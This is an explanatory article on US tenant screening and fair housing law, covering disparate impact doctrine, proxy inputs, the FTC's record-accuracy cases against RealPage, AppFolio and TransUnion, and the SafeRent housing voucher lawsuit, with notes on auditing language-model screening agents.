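# Tenant screening lawsuits and how to audit AI agents for hidden proxies

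## How tenant screening works and what discrimination law tests

Tenant screening means checking people who apply to rent a home. In the United States, the housing provider (the landlord or property manager who accepts or rejects the applicant) usually buys these checks from a screening company, which sells reports, scores or recommendations about rental applicants. Landlords used to rely on references and word of mouth. In the 1990s, as court records and credit information went digital, companies began to build private databases of income, credit, eviction and criminal records. Most landlords now consult reports drawn from such databases.

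A tenant screening report can sort people by race or disability without mentioning either. It can do this through proxies, which are inputs that are not protected traits but carry information about them. Since 2018, applicants and fair housing groups have sued screening companies over such inputs. One prominent case ended in a settlement and another in a win for the company. Language models that read applications and recommend decisions raise the same problem, and their inputs are harder to identify.

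### From form to decision

*Tenant Background Checks Market* (2022), a report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, describes the screening process based on a review of 17 screening companies. Suppose an applicant named Ruth wants to rent an apartment for $1,500 a month. She fills in a form with her Social Security number, past addresses and employer, and pays an application fee, typically $40 to $59, which usually covers the cost of her screening report. The screening company first verifies her identity by validating her Social Security number and pulling an address history. Some companies also use facial recognition to compare a selfie with her identity card.

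The company then gets her credit file from one or more of the three nationwide credit bureaus. The file shows her debts, late payments and accounts in collection, and usually comes with a general-purpose credit score. To verify her income, the company may call her employer, query a payroll database or ask her to link a bank account.

Eviction and criminal records are messier. They are spread across more than 13,000 courts, and no single government database combines them, so companies often buy them from data brokers, some of which copy court records in bulk and update them only occasionally. Many court files lack full identifying details, so software can match Ruth to the file of someone with a similar name. Looser matching finds more of her records but also more of other people's. Checking a record by hand costs about $7, while an automated pull rarely costs more than $1. Only five of the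 17 companies advertised any manual checking.

Rent payment history is the most relevant record, but by industry estimates only 1.7 to 2.3 percent of renters have it in their credit files. A prediction about whether Ruth will pay her rent therefore depends heavily on how she has paid everything else. The CFPB doubts that this is a good guide, since people seem to pay rent before other debts when money is short.

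Next the company turns the file into a result. Some products apply "knock-out" rules the housing provider has picked, such as rejecting anyone whose income is below three times the rent. Others compute a risk score and compare it with a cutoff. Either way, the output is often a recommendation to accept, accept with conditions such as a larger deposit, or reject. The leasing agent may get little else. The CFPB reproduced a sample report that contained a recommendation to reject, a score and the criteria behind it, but none of the court records. At that point a person can still approve Ruth or just pass the result on.

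If the provider turns Ruth down because of the report, it must give her an adverse action notice. Applicants often first learn from this notice which company screened them, but according to the CFPB, many landlords do not send these notices consistently. Landlords, unlike employers, do not have to warn applicants before acting on a background report, so Ruth may win her dispute after someone else has moved in.

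The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires that notice. It also requires screening companies to follow reasonable procedures for "maximum possible accuracy", investigate disputes, and drop most negative items, including arrests, after about seven years. Convictions can stay on a report indefinitely. Because the Act governs accuracy and disclosure, a report can comply with it fully and still be used in a rule that excludes a protected group, meaning people the law protects from discrimination based on a shared trait such as race or disability.

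### A list, a score and an agent

Tenant screening software works quite differently from product to product, which affects who is responsible for a denial and how anyone could audit it.

The simplest screening product is a filtered list of records. CoreLogic's CrimSAFE is the best documented example, because the federal appeals court ruling *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2d Cir. 2026) describes its settings in detail. The housing provider chooses which types of offense count, how severe they must be, whether a charge alone is enough, and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. CrimSAFE then searches CoreLogic's database and reports the records that match. The provider can let its on-site staff read the details or show them only whether the search found a record. The report also includes a "lease decision" based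 on the provider's criteria. With a product like this, anyone with access to the settings can read the rule and ask why a 30-year-old conviction should count.

A numerical score comes from a formula instead of such a list of settings. The company picks an outcome to predict, then fits a formula that gives each input a weight. The weights are usually secret. Companies also choose different outcomes. The CFPB found that TransUnion counted evictions, three or more late payments, and insufficient funds as bad results, while RealPage looked at defaults, the balance owed at departure, and the share of tenants who moved out. A tenant who pays late three times but always catches up could count as a bad result under TransUnion's definition but not under RealPage's. The choice of outcome also matters for discrimination, because the groups that pay late are not necessarily the groups that default. The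 CFPB knew of no objective validation of any of these models.

A screening agent is a language-model system that gathers or reads applicant information and makes or recommends a decision. It might read Ruth's pay stubs, a letter from her last landlord and her explanation of an old debt, then write a paragraph recommending rejection. Unlike a list or a score, which works from fixed fields, an agent can pick up anything in the documents, including a first name, the name of a church in a reference letter or the quality of someone's English, without anybody having decided beforehand that those things would count. Its written reasons are easier to read than a table of weights, but they may not describe what actually produced the recommendation.

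### Treatment and impact

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits housing discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin. A plaintiff can claim disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, and the plaintiff must prove discriminatory intent or motive. Examples include rejecting an applicant because she is Black and adopting a neutral-looking rule to keep Black tenants out. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule causes unjustified harm to a protected group, whatever the intent. If a manager applies one rule to everybody and never considers race, the plaintiff can claim only disparate impact.

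The Supreme Court did not decide whether the Act allowed disparate impact claims until *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). The case concerned federal tax credits for low-income housing, not tenant screening. A Dallas nonprofit argued that the Texas agency distributing the credits kept such housing in Black neighborhoods. The agency had approved credits for 49.7 percent of proposed non-elderly units in areas where less than 10 percent of residents were white, and for 37.4 percent in areas where at least 90 percent were.

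Five justices held that the Act does allow these claims. They reasoned that the Act makes it illegal not only to refuse to rent but to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race, and that those words refer to consequences. They also noted that when Congress amended the Act in 1988, nine appeals courts had already accepted disparate impact claims, and Congress left the key wording alone. Congress did add some exemptions, including one that permits landlords to reject people with convictions for making or distributing illegal drugs. If only intentional discrimination were illegal, that exemption would be unnecessary, since rejecting someone for a conviction is not rejecting them for their race. Justice Kennedy explained the point by noting that certain convictions "are correlated with sex and race", which means they can act as proxies for both.

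The same opinion is also the main source of limits on such claims. The majority worried that if statistics alone could create liability, companies and governments would adopt racial quotas to protect themselves. So a plaintiff has to identify a policy that causes the disparity, a requirement the Court called "robust causality", and defendants get leeway to explain the policy's purpose. The justices sounded doubtful about the Dallas claim itself, which they thought might amount to second-guessing a choice between two reasonable places to build.

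### The three-step test

Courts work through a disparate impact claim in three steps, which the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set out in a 2013 regulation. HUD (2026) has proposed removing the regulation, but the Second Circuit was still applying the steps in February 2026. Suppose a housing provider rejects everyone with a criminal conviction, however old, and Ruth has a six-year-old misdemeanor.

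1. The plaintiff must prove that the practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. Ruth's lawyers would have to show that the conviction rule itself, and not something else about the building or its applicants, turns away a larger share of a protected group.
2. The provider must then prove that the rule is necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory" interest. The safety of other residents is an obvious candidate.
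3. If the provider succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

In the Texas case, the courts disagreed about who had the burden of proof at step three. The trial judge required the agency to prove that no better alternative existed. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed because the plaintiff must prove that one does.

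The evidence for screening at steps two and three is weaker than the industry's marketing might suggest. The CFPB found no independent, public evidence that tenant screening reports reliably predict how people behave as renters. It also cites a 2019 study by Cael Warren of Wilder Research, done with four nonprofit housing providers, in which 11 of 15 categories of criminal offense did not appear to predict bad housing outcomes. The effect of a misdemeanor became insignificant after two years, and the effect of a felony after five. The study covered only affordable housing tenants at a few organizations, so its results may not apply to every building. Still, Ruth's lawyers could use them at step three to propose the same rule with a two-year limit for misdemeanors, which would let her in.

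Many plaintiffs lose at step one, or at least the courts disagree most about it. The Fifth Circuit reads *Inclusive Communities* as setting a more demanding test than HUD's regulation. The Ninth Circuit requires proof that the challenged policy, "and not some other factor or policy", produced the disparity. The Second Circuit does not think the words "robust causality" created a new rule, but it does require a direct link between the defendant's conduct and the denial, and that requirement decided the CoreLogic case. *Pleading for Housing Justice* (Morris-Sammons, 2025) argues that the causation requirement has made courts ignore the history behind segregation. That criticism may be fair, but an auditor still has to work with the doctrine. The Ninth Circuit's wording is a decent specification for an audit, which should identify the particular rule or input that produced the disparity and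 rule out other explanations.

### What an approval ratio can show

The usual measure of a disparity is the approval ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a provider approves 60 of 100 Black applicants and 80 of 100 white applicants, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

A ratio like that does not decide a case by itself under *Inclusive Communities*, which also sets no numerical threshold. The legal reason is that the ratio bears on only part of step one, and the provider may have a good answer at step two. There is also a statistical reason not to rely on the ratio alone, which an invented example makes clearer.

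Suppose a company has two buildings. The first has plenty of vacancies and approves 90 percent of applicants. The second is nearly full, takes qualified people in the order they apply, and approves 30 percent. Within each building, Black and white applicants have the same chance of approval.

| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Building with vacancies (90% approved) | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 |
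| Nearly full building (30% approved) | 24 of 80 | 6 of 20 |
| Both buildings | 42 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

The company-wide ratio is 0.42 / 0.78, or about 0.54, but the ratio inside each building is 1, so the whole gap comes from where people applied. Advertising, prices, or steering by agents may have influenced where they applied, and that might be illegal, but the screening rule would not be the cause.

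The ratio is also unreliable in small samples. If three of five applicants in one group are approved and four of five in another, the ratio is again 0.75, but one different decision would erase the gap. A ratio of 1 doesn't rule out discrimination either. A manager who rejects one applicant for being Muslim has broken the law even if the building's overall approval rates are equal across groups, and two unfair rules with opposite effects can cancel out in the total.

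### Three ways a proxy works

People use the word "proxy" for at least three different problems. The law treats them differently, and so do the repairs.

**The input is useful only because it tracks group membership.** Suppose a company trains a score on the past approvals of one manager, who used to turn away Hispanic families. The manager rejected most applicants who asked for the Spanish-language form, so the form's language predicts rejection and the score gives it weight, even though it doesn't help predict who pays rent. One can check for this by testing whether the input still predicts the outcome within each group. Let *Y* be the outcome the score predicts, *X* the input and *G* the group. If P(*Y* | *X*, *G*) = P(*Y* | *G*), then *X* predicts *Y* only through its correlation with *G*.

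If someone chose the input for that reason, this is disparate treatment, and the input's neutral label is no defense. If the pattern came from training and no one intended it, the plaintiff will have difficulty proving motive and will probably rely on disparate impact. The provider will then struggle at step two to name a legitimate interest served by using the language of a form. The Supreme Court has said that one merit of disparate impact claims is that they can expose "disguised animus" that is not easily classified as disparate treatment.

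**The input predicts the outcome but burdens groups unequally.** Credit scores are the standard example. Suppose that 15 percent of tenants with a score below 600 later miss rent, compared with 8 percent of those above it, and that these rates are the same within every racial group. Suppose also that 40 percent of Black applicants and 20 percent of white applicants score below 600. A cutoff at 600 then approves 60 percent of Black applicants and 80 percent of white applicants, the same ratio of 0.75 as before, and 85 percent of the applicants it rejects would have paid.

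Only disparate impact covers this, and the result is hard to predict. The provider has a real interest in collecting rent, so the case will probably depend on whether the plaintiff can find an alternative that protects the rent about as well with a smaller gap between groups, perhaps a lower cutoff or a record of past rent payments. The law exempts screening for convictions for making or distributing drugs, however unequal the burden.

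**A missing fact makes another input misleading for one group.** Ruth earns $1,400 a month, and the provider requires three times the $1,500 rent, or $4,500, so she fails. But she has a housing voucher, a public subsidy under which an agency pays all or part of a tenant's rent directly to the housing provider. The agency will pay $1,200, leaving Ruth to pay $300. Three times that is $900, so she would pass if the rule counted only her share. Her income figure is accurate, but comparing it with the full rent is misleading for a person with a voucher, and the rule had no place to record one.

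Plaintiffs who sued the screening company SafeRent made a similar allegation, that its score failed to account for vouchers. SafeRent settled, so the claim remains an allegation. *AI + Tenant Screening* (2026), a fact sheet from the civil rights coalition The Leadership Conference, describes another version of the problem. Tenants whose landlord ignores code violations are sometimes advised to withhold rent until the landlord makes repairs or files for eviction, which puts the matter before a judge. Even if the court dismisses the case, the filing can show up in background checks for years. A report that lists filings without their outcomes makes a tenant whose case was dismissed look like one who lost.

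Vouchers are not on the Fair Housing Act's list of traits, so a plaintiff bringing a federal disparate impact claim must also show that voucher holders among the affected applicants belong disproportionately to a group that is on the list. The alternative at step three is then easy to propose, because it is the same rule with the voucher included. Noticing the problem is harder. Deleting inputs one at a time to see which of them drives the disparity would point to income, which is a sensible thing to check. To find the actual fault, someone has to think of the voucher, add it to Ruth's file and run the decision again.

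## Federal cases about wrong records, 2018 to 2023

Many tenant screening reports contain wrong facts. Between 2018 and 2023 the federal government brought three cases over wrong records, against RealPage, AppFolio and TransUnion's rental screening business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares enforcement of the Fair Credit Reporting Act with the CFPB, investigated all three. None of the cases alleged discrimination. The companies settled without admitting the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true. The complaints describe step by step how software can attach a stranger's record to an applicant.

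### RealPage and the wrong person's record

The FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2018) covers how, from January 2012 to September 2017, RealPage matched applicants to criminal records. A landlord entered an applicant's name and date of birth, and software searched criminal records nationwide and returned a report almost at once.

Only the last name had to match exactly. A first name counted as a match if it shared its first three letters with the name on the record or sounded like it. An Anthony Jones could be matched to the record of an Antonio or Antoinette Jones with the same date of birth, and a Brianna Smith to Brittany Smith's. If the record gave only a year of birth, a matching year was enough. If the names matched exactly, the year could be off by one.

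RealPage then removed some records from states with no connection to the applicant or the property. If the application stated a gender, it also removed records showing a different one. According to the FTC, the company had no procedure for checking whether the remaining records made sense together. Some reports combined the records of several people with different names, and some sex offender entries came with photographs of several different people.

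RealPage agreed to pay $3 million, which the FTC called its largest civil penalty against a background screening company at the time. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment* (2018) permanently requires RealPage to keep reasonable procedures for "maximum possible accuracy", which the Act already required. The order doesn't specify how closely a name or birth date must match.

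RealPage said in a statement that the settlement required no change to its current practices, because it had introduced new matching software in September 2017. It also said that the FTC had questioned only "a minuscule fraction" of its results, and that most courts leave Social Security and driver's license numbers out of their public records. The missing identifiers are a real difficulty for any screening company. The FTC alleged wrong records in "numerous instances" but gave no error rate, so it is hard to judge how common the errors were.

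### How many false matches to expect

A rule that sounds fairly strict can still produce many false matches, because the software compares each applicant with so many people. Suppose an applicant named Maria Garcia has no criminal record, and the software compares her with 2 million people who do. The numbers here are invented.

- Of those 2 million people, 0.5 percent have the surname Garcia.
- Of those Garcias, 4 percent have a first name that passes the loose test, such as Marisol, Mario or Margarita.
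- Their birth dates are spread evenly over 40 years, so 1 in 14,600 shares Maria's exact date and 1 in 40 shares her year.
- One record in ten gives only the year of birth.

The expected number of false matches is *N* × *s* × *f* × *d*, where *N* is the number of people with records, *s* is the share with the surname, *f* is the share of those whose first name passes, and *d* is the chance that the birth date passes. Here *d* = 0.9 × (1/14,600) + 0.1 × (1/40), or about 0.00256. The table also shows an applicant whose surname is a hundred times rarer.

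| People remaining after each step | Common surname (0.5%) | Rare surname (0.005%) |
|---|---|---|
| People with criminal records | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Same surname | 10,000 | 100 |
| First name passes | 400 | 4 |
| Birth date passes | about 1 | about 0.01 |

Maria can expect one false match on average. If such matches occur independently, about 64 percent of applicants in her position would get at least one, compared with 1 percent of those with the rare surname.

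Almost all of Maria's risk comes from the 10% of records that lack a full birth date. If the company ignored those records, her expected number of false matches would fall from about 1 to 0.025. But it would also miss some real convictions, which landlords pay it to find. Chopra (2020), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, worried that screening companies have a market incentive to produce false positives. That incentive seems plausible to me, since a landlord may well hear about a conviction the report missed but will rarely learn that a rejected applicant was the wrong Maria Garcia.

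A private class action produced a more specific rule than the FTC's order did. According to *Class Action Alleges TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions Submitted Grossly Inaccurate Report*, TransUnion agreed in 2022 to pay $11.5 million and to stop linking anyone to a criminal record unless a date of birth, Social Security number or address matches as well as the name.

### Why the errors can fall unevenly

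The two columns in the table differ only in how common the surname is. If common surnames were equally frequent in every ethnic group, people named Garcia or Smith would still get more false matches, but there would be no gap between groups. When one group's surnames are more concentrated, its members get more false matches on average.

Suppose two groups are the same size and have the same number of people with criminal records. In the first, ten surnames each cover 3 percent of people. In the second, ten surnames each cover 0.5 percent. Everyone else has a surname rare enough to ignore. The chance that a random applicant shares a surname with a random record holder from the same group is the sum of the squared shares:

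- First group: 10 × 0.03² = 0.009
- Second group: 10 × 0.005² = 0.00025

Applicants in the first group therefore face 36 times as many records under their surname, even though the groups have the same number of people with records. Real gaps will differ, because groups vary in size and in how often their members have records, and many surnames are common in several groups. Still, surname can act as a proxy even if nobody includes it in a score. The matching software uses the surname to attach someone else's criminal record to the applicant, and the score or rule then uses that record as if it were correct.

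Chopra made the same basic argument in 2020 as an FTC commissioner. He was running the CFPB when it issued *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an advisory opinion that matching records by name alone violates the Act. Banker & Tradesman quoted the agency as saying that mistaken identity is likely to be more common among Hispanic, Black and Asian people because those populations have "less surname diversity" than the white population.

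The CFPB repeated its legal position in November 2022, when it published two reports on tenant screening. One drew on about 26,700 complaints renters submitted between January 2019 and September 2022, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Purported Problems with Tenant Background Checks* (2022). That total can't be used to compare error rates between groups, and it leaves out renters who never found an error or never complained. The CFPB's inference from surnames that error rates differ by ethnicity is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the difference is.

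### AppFolio and data sold "as is"

RealPage ran its own matching software, while AppFolio bought criminal and eviction records from CoreLogic, the company behind CrimSAFE, and passed them on to property managers. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020), filed at the FTC's request, quotes AppFolio's contract with CoreLogic. CoreLogic supplied its data "as is" and warned that a record that appeared to match an applicant could belong to someone else. AppFolio agreed to make reasonable efforts to verify the records, or to have its customers do so.

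The government alleged that AppFolio mostly relied on CoreLogic's matching and knew little about how it worked. As a result, some reports included records of people with a different name or birth date. Others left out the outcome of a case or the type of offense, or listed the same case more than once. AppFolio also reported evictions and criminal charges without convictions that were more than seven years old, which the Act generally forbids.

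AppFolio agreed to pay $4.25 million. The Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment* (2020) bars it from reporting those old records and requires reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, so it again mostly restates the law. Chopra cast the only vote against the settlement, partly for that reason and partly because rejected applicants got nothing. Slaughter supported the penalty as a deterrent in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (2020), but agreed that the money would go to the Treasury and not to the victims.

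### TransUnion and eviction records

The third case went further on both points. The FTC's *Complaint* (2023), brought jointly with the CFPB, concerned eviction records that TransUnion bought from another supplier, LexisNexis, also "as is". TransUnion sold hundreds of thousands of reports with such records every year. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2023) sets a specific remedy for each alleged fault.

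| Alleged fault | What the order requires |
|---|---|
| Each filing in an eviction case appeared as a separate entry | Report only the latest filing that shows the outcome |
| Outcomes were missing or wrong, including dismissed cases shown as wins for the landlord | Report outcomes accurately and leave out cases without a final one |
| A field called "Judgment Amount" often held whatever the landlord claimed | Report only what a court awarded, or what the tenant has paid toward it |
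| Reports included cases that courts had sealed | Adopt procedures to keep sealed cases out |
| Applicants who asked for their file saw the court named as the source, but not LexisNexis | Name every supplier |

The duplicate entries were especially misleading. If a tenant had two eviction cases with two filings each, the report could show four entries, with the two cases' entries mixed together. TransUnion began grouping entries from the same case in April 2021, after the FTC formally demanded information from the company.

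TransUnion missed sealed cases because the updates from LexisNexis had a gap. If a case was more than a year old and its only entry was the landlord's original filing, the update might not show that a court had since sealed it. The agencies alleged that TransUnion knew about this possible gap by June 2018 and had no procedure to deal with it until November 2021.

Naming the supplier lets an applicant dispute a wrong record at its source. If she corrects only one company's report, the same error may appear in another's.

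TransUnion agreed to pay $11 million for affected consumers and a $4 million penalty. Those eligible for payment included people who had disputed an eviction record and got it changed. They also included people whom TransUnion had recommended rejecting because of an eviction record, when it held a record for them with no final outcome. The second group didn't have to prove that the landlord followed the recommendation. The order also requires TransUnion to look for the causes of repeated disputes, and to give landlords a template for rejection notices that prompts them to attach the report and state the main reason.

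In a statement to WTOP, TransUnion attributed the settlement to the agencies' "evolving regulatory objectives" and predicted that its changes to eviction reporting would soon become standard in the industry (*TransUnion accused of illegal practice with rental background checks*, 2023).

### What remains in force in late 2026

The accuracy injunctions in all three orders are permanent, but the companies' duty to notify the government of certain corporate changes is temporary. It lasts ten years for RealPage and AppFolio, until about 2028 and 2030 respectively, and five years for TransUnion, until October 2028.

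The TransUnion rental screening order came from a federal court, which kept the power to modify it. In November 2025, the CFPB ended a different TransUnion order before it was due to expire. That order concerned security freezes on credit reports, according to Bloomberg Law's *TransUnion Wins Latest Escape From Biden-Era CFPB Settlement* (2025).

Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that the CFPB has withdrawn earlier credit-reporting guidance and largely suspended new enforcement in the area, so applicants can't count on it to enforce its 2021 position on name-only matching. The accuracy requirement itself is in the Act, however, and the FTC still brings cases under it. In July 2026 the FTC announced a case against the screening company RentGrow that included the familiar allegation that one conviction or eviction appeared as several entries (Orrick, 2026). A court has since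 entered an order with a $2.25 million penalty, according to GRC Report's *RentGrow to Pay $2.25 Million to Resolve Tenant Screening Allegations*.

### Accurate records can still exclude people

A landlord can apply a rule that excludes a protected group even when the report has none of these faults. For example, the TransUnion order keeps unresolved eviction cases out of reports but allows dismissed cases if the report shows the dismissal. A landlord who rejects anyone with an eviction filing would still reject a tenant whose case was dismissed.

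The three complaints did not address this, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act didn't require the government to compare approval rates or examine landlords' rules. Chopra also wanted the Department of Justice to investigate AppFolio under the Fair Housing Act, and noted that criminal records raise concerns about discriminatory effects "even when those records are accurate". His dissent also suggested that better accuracy could count as a less discriminatory alternative. Careful matching would serve a landlord's interest in safety at least as well as loose matching, while sparing people who merely share a name with someone convicted of a crime.

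An auditor would find most of the faults in these cases by comparing the screening reports with the original court files. This check would not flag a dismissal that was reported accurately.

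## The SafeRent case, 2022 to 2024: a score that ignored housing vouchers

In the spring of 2021, Mary Louis applied for an apartment at Granada Highlands, a complex in Malden, Massachusetts. Louis is a Black woman whose housing voucher covered about 69 percent of her rent. She said she had paid her rent on time or early for at least 16 years, though she had debts unrelated to housing. Metropolitan Management Group, which managed the complex, rejected her because of a low score from SafeRent Solutions, a screening company formerly called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions.

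Louis sued both companies in May 2022. She argued that the score was based on the wrong facts, because it included her debts and left out her voucher. The federal accuracy cases, by contrast, depended on wrong records. SafeRent denied leaving vouchers out and settled in 2024, before any court ruled on whether it had.

### How the score worked

Louis's co-plaintiffs were Monica Douglas, also a Black voucher holder, and the Community Action Agency of Somerville, a nonprofit that helps people with vouchers find homes. The federal judge in the case, Angel Kelley (2023), summarized their allegations about the score in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. They alleged that a formula combined an applicant's credit history, bankruptcies, past-due accounts, payment performance and eviction history into a number from 200 to 800, with higher numbers meaning lower risk. They also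 alleged that SafeRent did not disclose how much each factor counted or exactly where its data came from, and that housing providers could not change the formula.

Housing providers chose the cutoff without seeing what went into the score. The plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2022) gives the example of a provider that accepts anyone scoring at least 500, accepts people between 450 and 499 with conditions, and rejects everyone else. SafeRent applied the cutoff and sent back the result.

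SafeRent said in its marketing that a provider could "generally expect" an applicant with a score of 395 to do better than one with 385. The company also said that tools of this kind "automate human judgement". Some customers seem to have let the score replace their own judgement. Staff at one property wrote that they passed the applicant's information to SafeRent, waited for a passing score, and had no need to know why anyone failed.

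Metropolitan rejected Louis on May 27. On July 6 she emailed Metropolitan, offering references from two landlords and from employers. Metropolitan replied four minutes later that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". Louis rented another apartment for $200 more a month, in an area that she said had more crime.

Douglas's voucher paid about 57 percent of her rent, and her record included an eviction, which she said happened because her landlord wanted the apartment for a relative. Corcoran Management Company rejected her over her SafeRent score and turned down her first appeal. It accepted her after a tenants' group, City Life/Vida Urbana, helped her appeal again, so at least one landlord could overrule the score.

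Delays like this can cause someone to lose a voucher. According to the plaintiffs, a new voucher initially lasts 120 days, and the housing authority can refuse to extend it if the holder has not found a home by then. The Somerville agency said it therefore could not keep sending clients to landlords who used SafeRent, who tended to be the largest.

### From unpaid debts to a racial disparity

The plaintiffs' argument connects a credit file to a racial disparity in four steps.

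1. The score counts debts that have little to do with rent.
2. Black and Hispanic people have lower credit scores on average than white people, so the formula gives them lower SafeRent scores.
3. Landlords reject people with low SafeRent scores, so they reject Black and Hispanic applicants more often.
4. The formula leaves out the voucher, which is the best reason to expect that the landlord will get paid.

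For the first step, the plaintiffs noted that lenders' credit scores ignore income and predict whether someone will fall 90 days behind on a loan, not on rent. They also cited a 2019 Federal Reserve survey. Among respondents who expected to put off at least one bill, 45 percent expected to put off a credit card bill and 23 percent their rent or mortgage.

The survey supports the CFPB's point that people put rent first, but it doesn't show that credit history is useless. Someone who misses card payments could still be more likely to miss rent than someone who pays every bill. Testing this would require comparing the rent payments of tenants with good and bad credit, preferably among voucher holders.

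To illustrate the fourth step, suppose an apartment rents for $2,000 a month and the voucher covers 69 percent of the rent, as Louis's did. The housing authority pays the landlord $1,380 and the tenant owes $620.

Now suppose the tenant's credit history implies a 15 percent chance that she will miss her payment each month. Without a voucher, the landlord's expected loss is 0.15 × $2,000 = $300 a month. With the voucher, it is 0.15 × $620 = $93. Her chance of missing a payment would have to be $300 / $620 = 48 percent for the expected loss with the voucher to reach $300. The 15 percent is invented, and the calculation leaves out other costs, such as damage and eviction proceedings. Still, a formula that gives both tenants the same score doesn't account for the landlord having $620 a month at risk with the voucher and $2,000 without it.

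The voucher payment also adjusts when a tenant's income changes. If the rent is within a local limit, a family generally pays 30 percent of its adjusted income, so a tenant whose share is $620 has an adjusted income of about $2,070 a month. If she lost half of that, her share would fall to $310 and the authority's would rise to $1,690 once it had processed the change, while a tenant without a voucher would still owe the full $2,000.

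Louis's voucher was fairly typical. In Massachusetts in 2021, housing authorities paid landlords an average of $1,159 a month per voucher, and tenants spent an average of $423 on rent and utilities.

### Two uses of the voucher argument

Leaving vouchers out of the score supports two legal claims. Massachusetts law, unlike the Fair Housing Act, protects people who receive housing subsidies, so the plaintiffs could argue directly under state law that the score harmed voucher holders of every race.

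The federal claim had to be about race. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2023), a brief on how to interpret the Fair Housing Act, the U.S. Department of Justice summarized the plaintiffs' argument that the formula counted debts irrelevant to rent and omitted the voucher, which was highly relevant. The brief also noted their claim that Black and Hispanic applicants are more likely than white applicants to use vouchers. If so, omitting vouchers hurts Black and Hispanic applicants more. About 24 percent of voucher holders in Massachusetts were Black and 31 percent were Hispanic.

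This works when comparing all Black applicants with all white applicants. It works less well when comparing only voucher holders, as SafeRent wanted. Suppose SafeRent added 60 points to every voucher holder's score. The gap between the average scores of Black and white voucher holders would stay the same. In that comparison the gap comes from credit history, and the voucher argument mainly helps answer SafeRent's justification. A landlord's interest in collecting rent is a weaker reason to reject people over their credit when a public agency pays most of the rent.

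Including the voucher in the score is also a less discriminatory alternative. The plaintiffs proposed two others. SafeRent could ignore debts unrelated to housing, or count them only for applicants without landlord references. Either change would have removed Louis's debts from her score, but nobody outside the companies could tell whether she would then have passed, because the complaint stated neither her score nor Metropolitan's cutoff.

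### What the credit figures imply

The plaintiffs said that in October 2021 the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. They also gave the share of each group with a "subprime" score, meaning one low enough that lenders offer worse terms or none. If a landlord rejected everyone with a subprime score and accepted everyone else, the approval ratios would be as follows.

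| | Subprime | Approved | Approval ratio, compared with white consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black consumers | 45.1% | 54.9% | 0.549 / 0.817 = 0.67 |
| Hispanic consumers | 31.5% | 68.5% | 0.685 / 0.817 = 0.84 |
| White consumers | 18.3% | 81.7% | 1 |

The hypothetical rule would reject Black consumers about 2.5 times as often as white consumers. There are three reasons not to treat this ratio as an estimate for SafeRent.

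The SafeRent score combined credit history with eviction history and whatever rental payment data the company had. Each landlord set its own cutoff.

It is also not entirely clear whom the figures describe. The plaintiffs took them from the Urban Institute, a research organization, and presented them as covering Black, Hispanic and white consumers. Elsewhere in the complaint, they cited the same Urban Institute publication for statements about majority-Black communities, so the shares may describe people who live in such communities, whatever their race.

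Most importantly, figures for consumers in general may not apply to voucher holders. Voucher holders all have low incomes, so the racial gap in their credit scores could be narrower. If 55 percent of Black voucher holders and 50 percent of white voucher holders had subprime scores, for example, the same rule would approve 45 percent of the Black voucher holders and 50 percent of the white ones, a ratio of 0.90 instead of 0.67. The gap could also be at least as wide as in the general population. The plaintiffs had no figures for voucher holders.

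### The defendants' objections

In October 2022, SafeRent and Metropolitan asked Kelley to dismiss the case. At that stage, Kelley had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true and decide whether they made the claims plausible, without weighing evidence.

The defendants mainly objected that the plaintiffs had no statistics on the score itself. SafeRent Solutions (2022) noted that the complaint did not compare how often landlords rejected Black, Hispanic and white voucher holders. Metropolitan Management Group (2022) did not dispute the racial gaps in credit across the country, which it called "troubling". But it said that Louis had not alleged any such gap among applicants to Granada Highlands, or even stated what share of the tenants there were Black or had vouchers.

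Kelley answered that the gap followed from what the plaintiffs did allege. If low credit scores make rejection more likely, and Black people, Hispanic people and voucher holders are more likely to have them, a policy that relies on credit scores will reject these groups more often. Leaving out the voucher increases this risk. Disparate impact law covers practices that "predictably will cause" a discriminatory effect, so the plaintiffs did not need measured outcomes to get past this stage.

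That inference is plausible but not certain. SafeRent Solutions (2023) argued in a second brief that a gap in scores does not necessarily lead to a gap in who gets housing, which is arithmetically correct. If a landlord set its cutoff at 250, nearly everyone might pass, even if the groups' average scores were far apart. But the plaintiffs lacked the scores and cutoffs that SafeRent and its customers had.

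SafeRent also objected to the general-population data, arguing that housing authorities may deny people vouchers because of poor credit, so voucher holders might have better credit than other low-income people. The Department of Justice replied that courts often don't require such specific figures even later in a case, and cited a New York decision that allowed national statistics as evidence about a local housing market. Kelley accepted the general figures for the time being. She relied partly on an early ruling in the CoreLogic case that requiring statistics on the affected groups at this stage was too strict, and she did not separately discuss the comparison among voucher holders. At a trial, this objection could have seriously weakened the plaintiffs' case, given how much the ratio changes in the example above.

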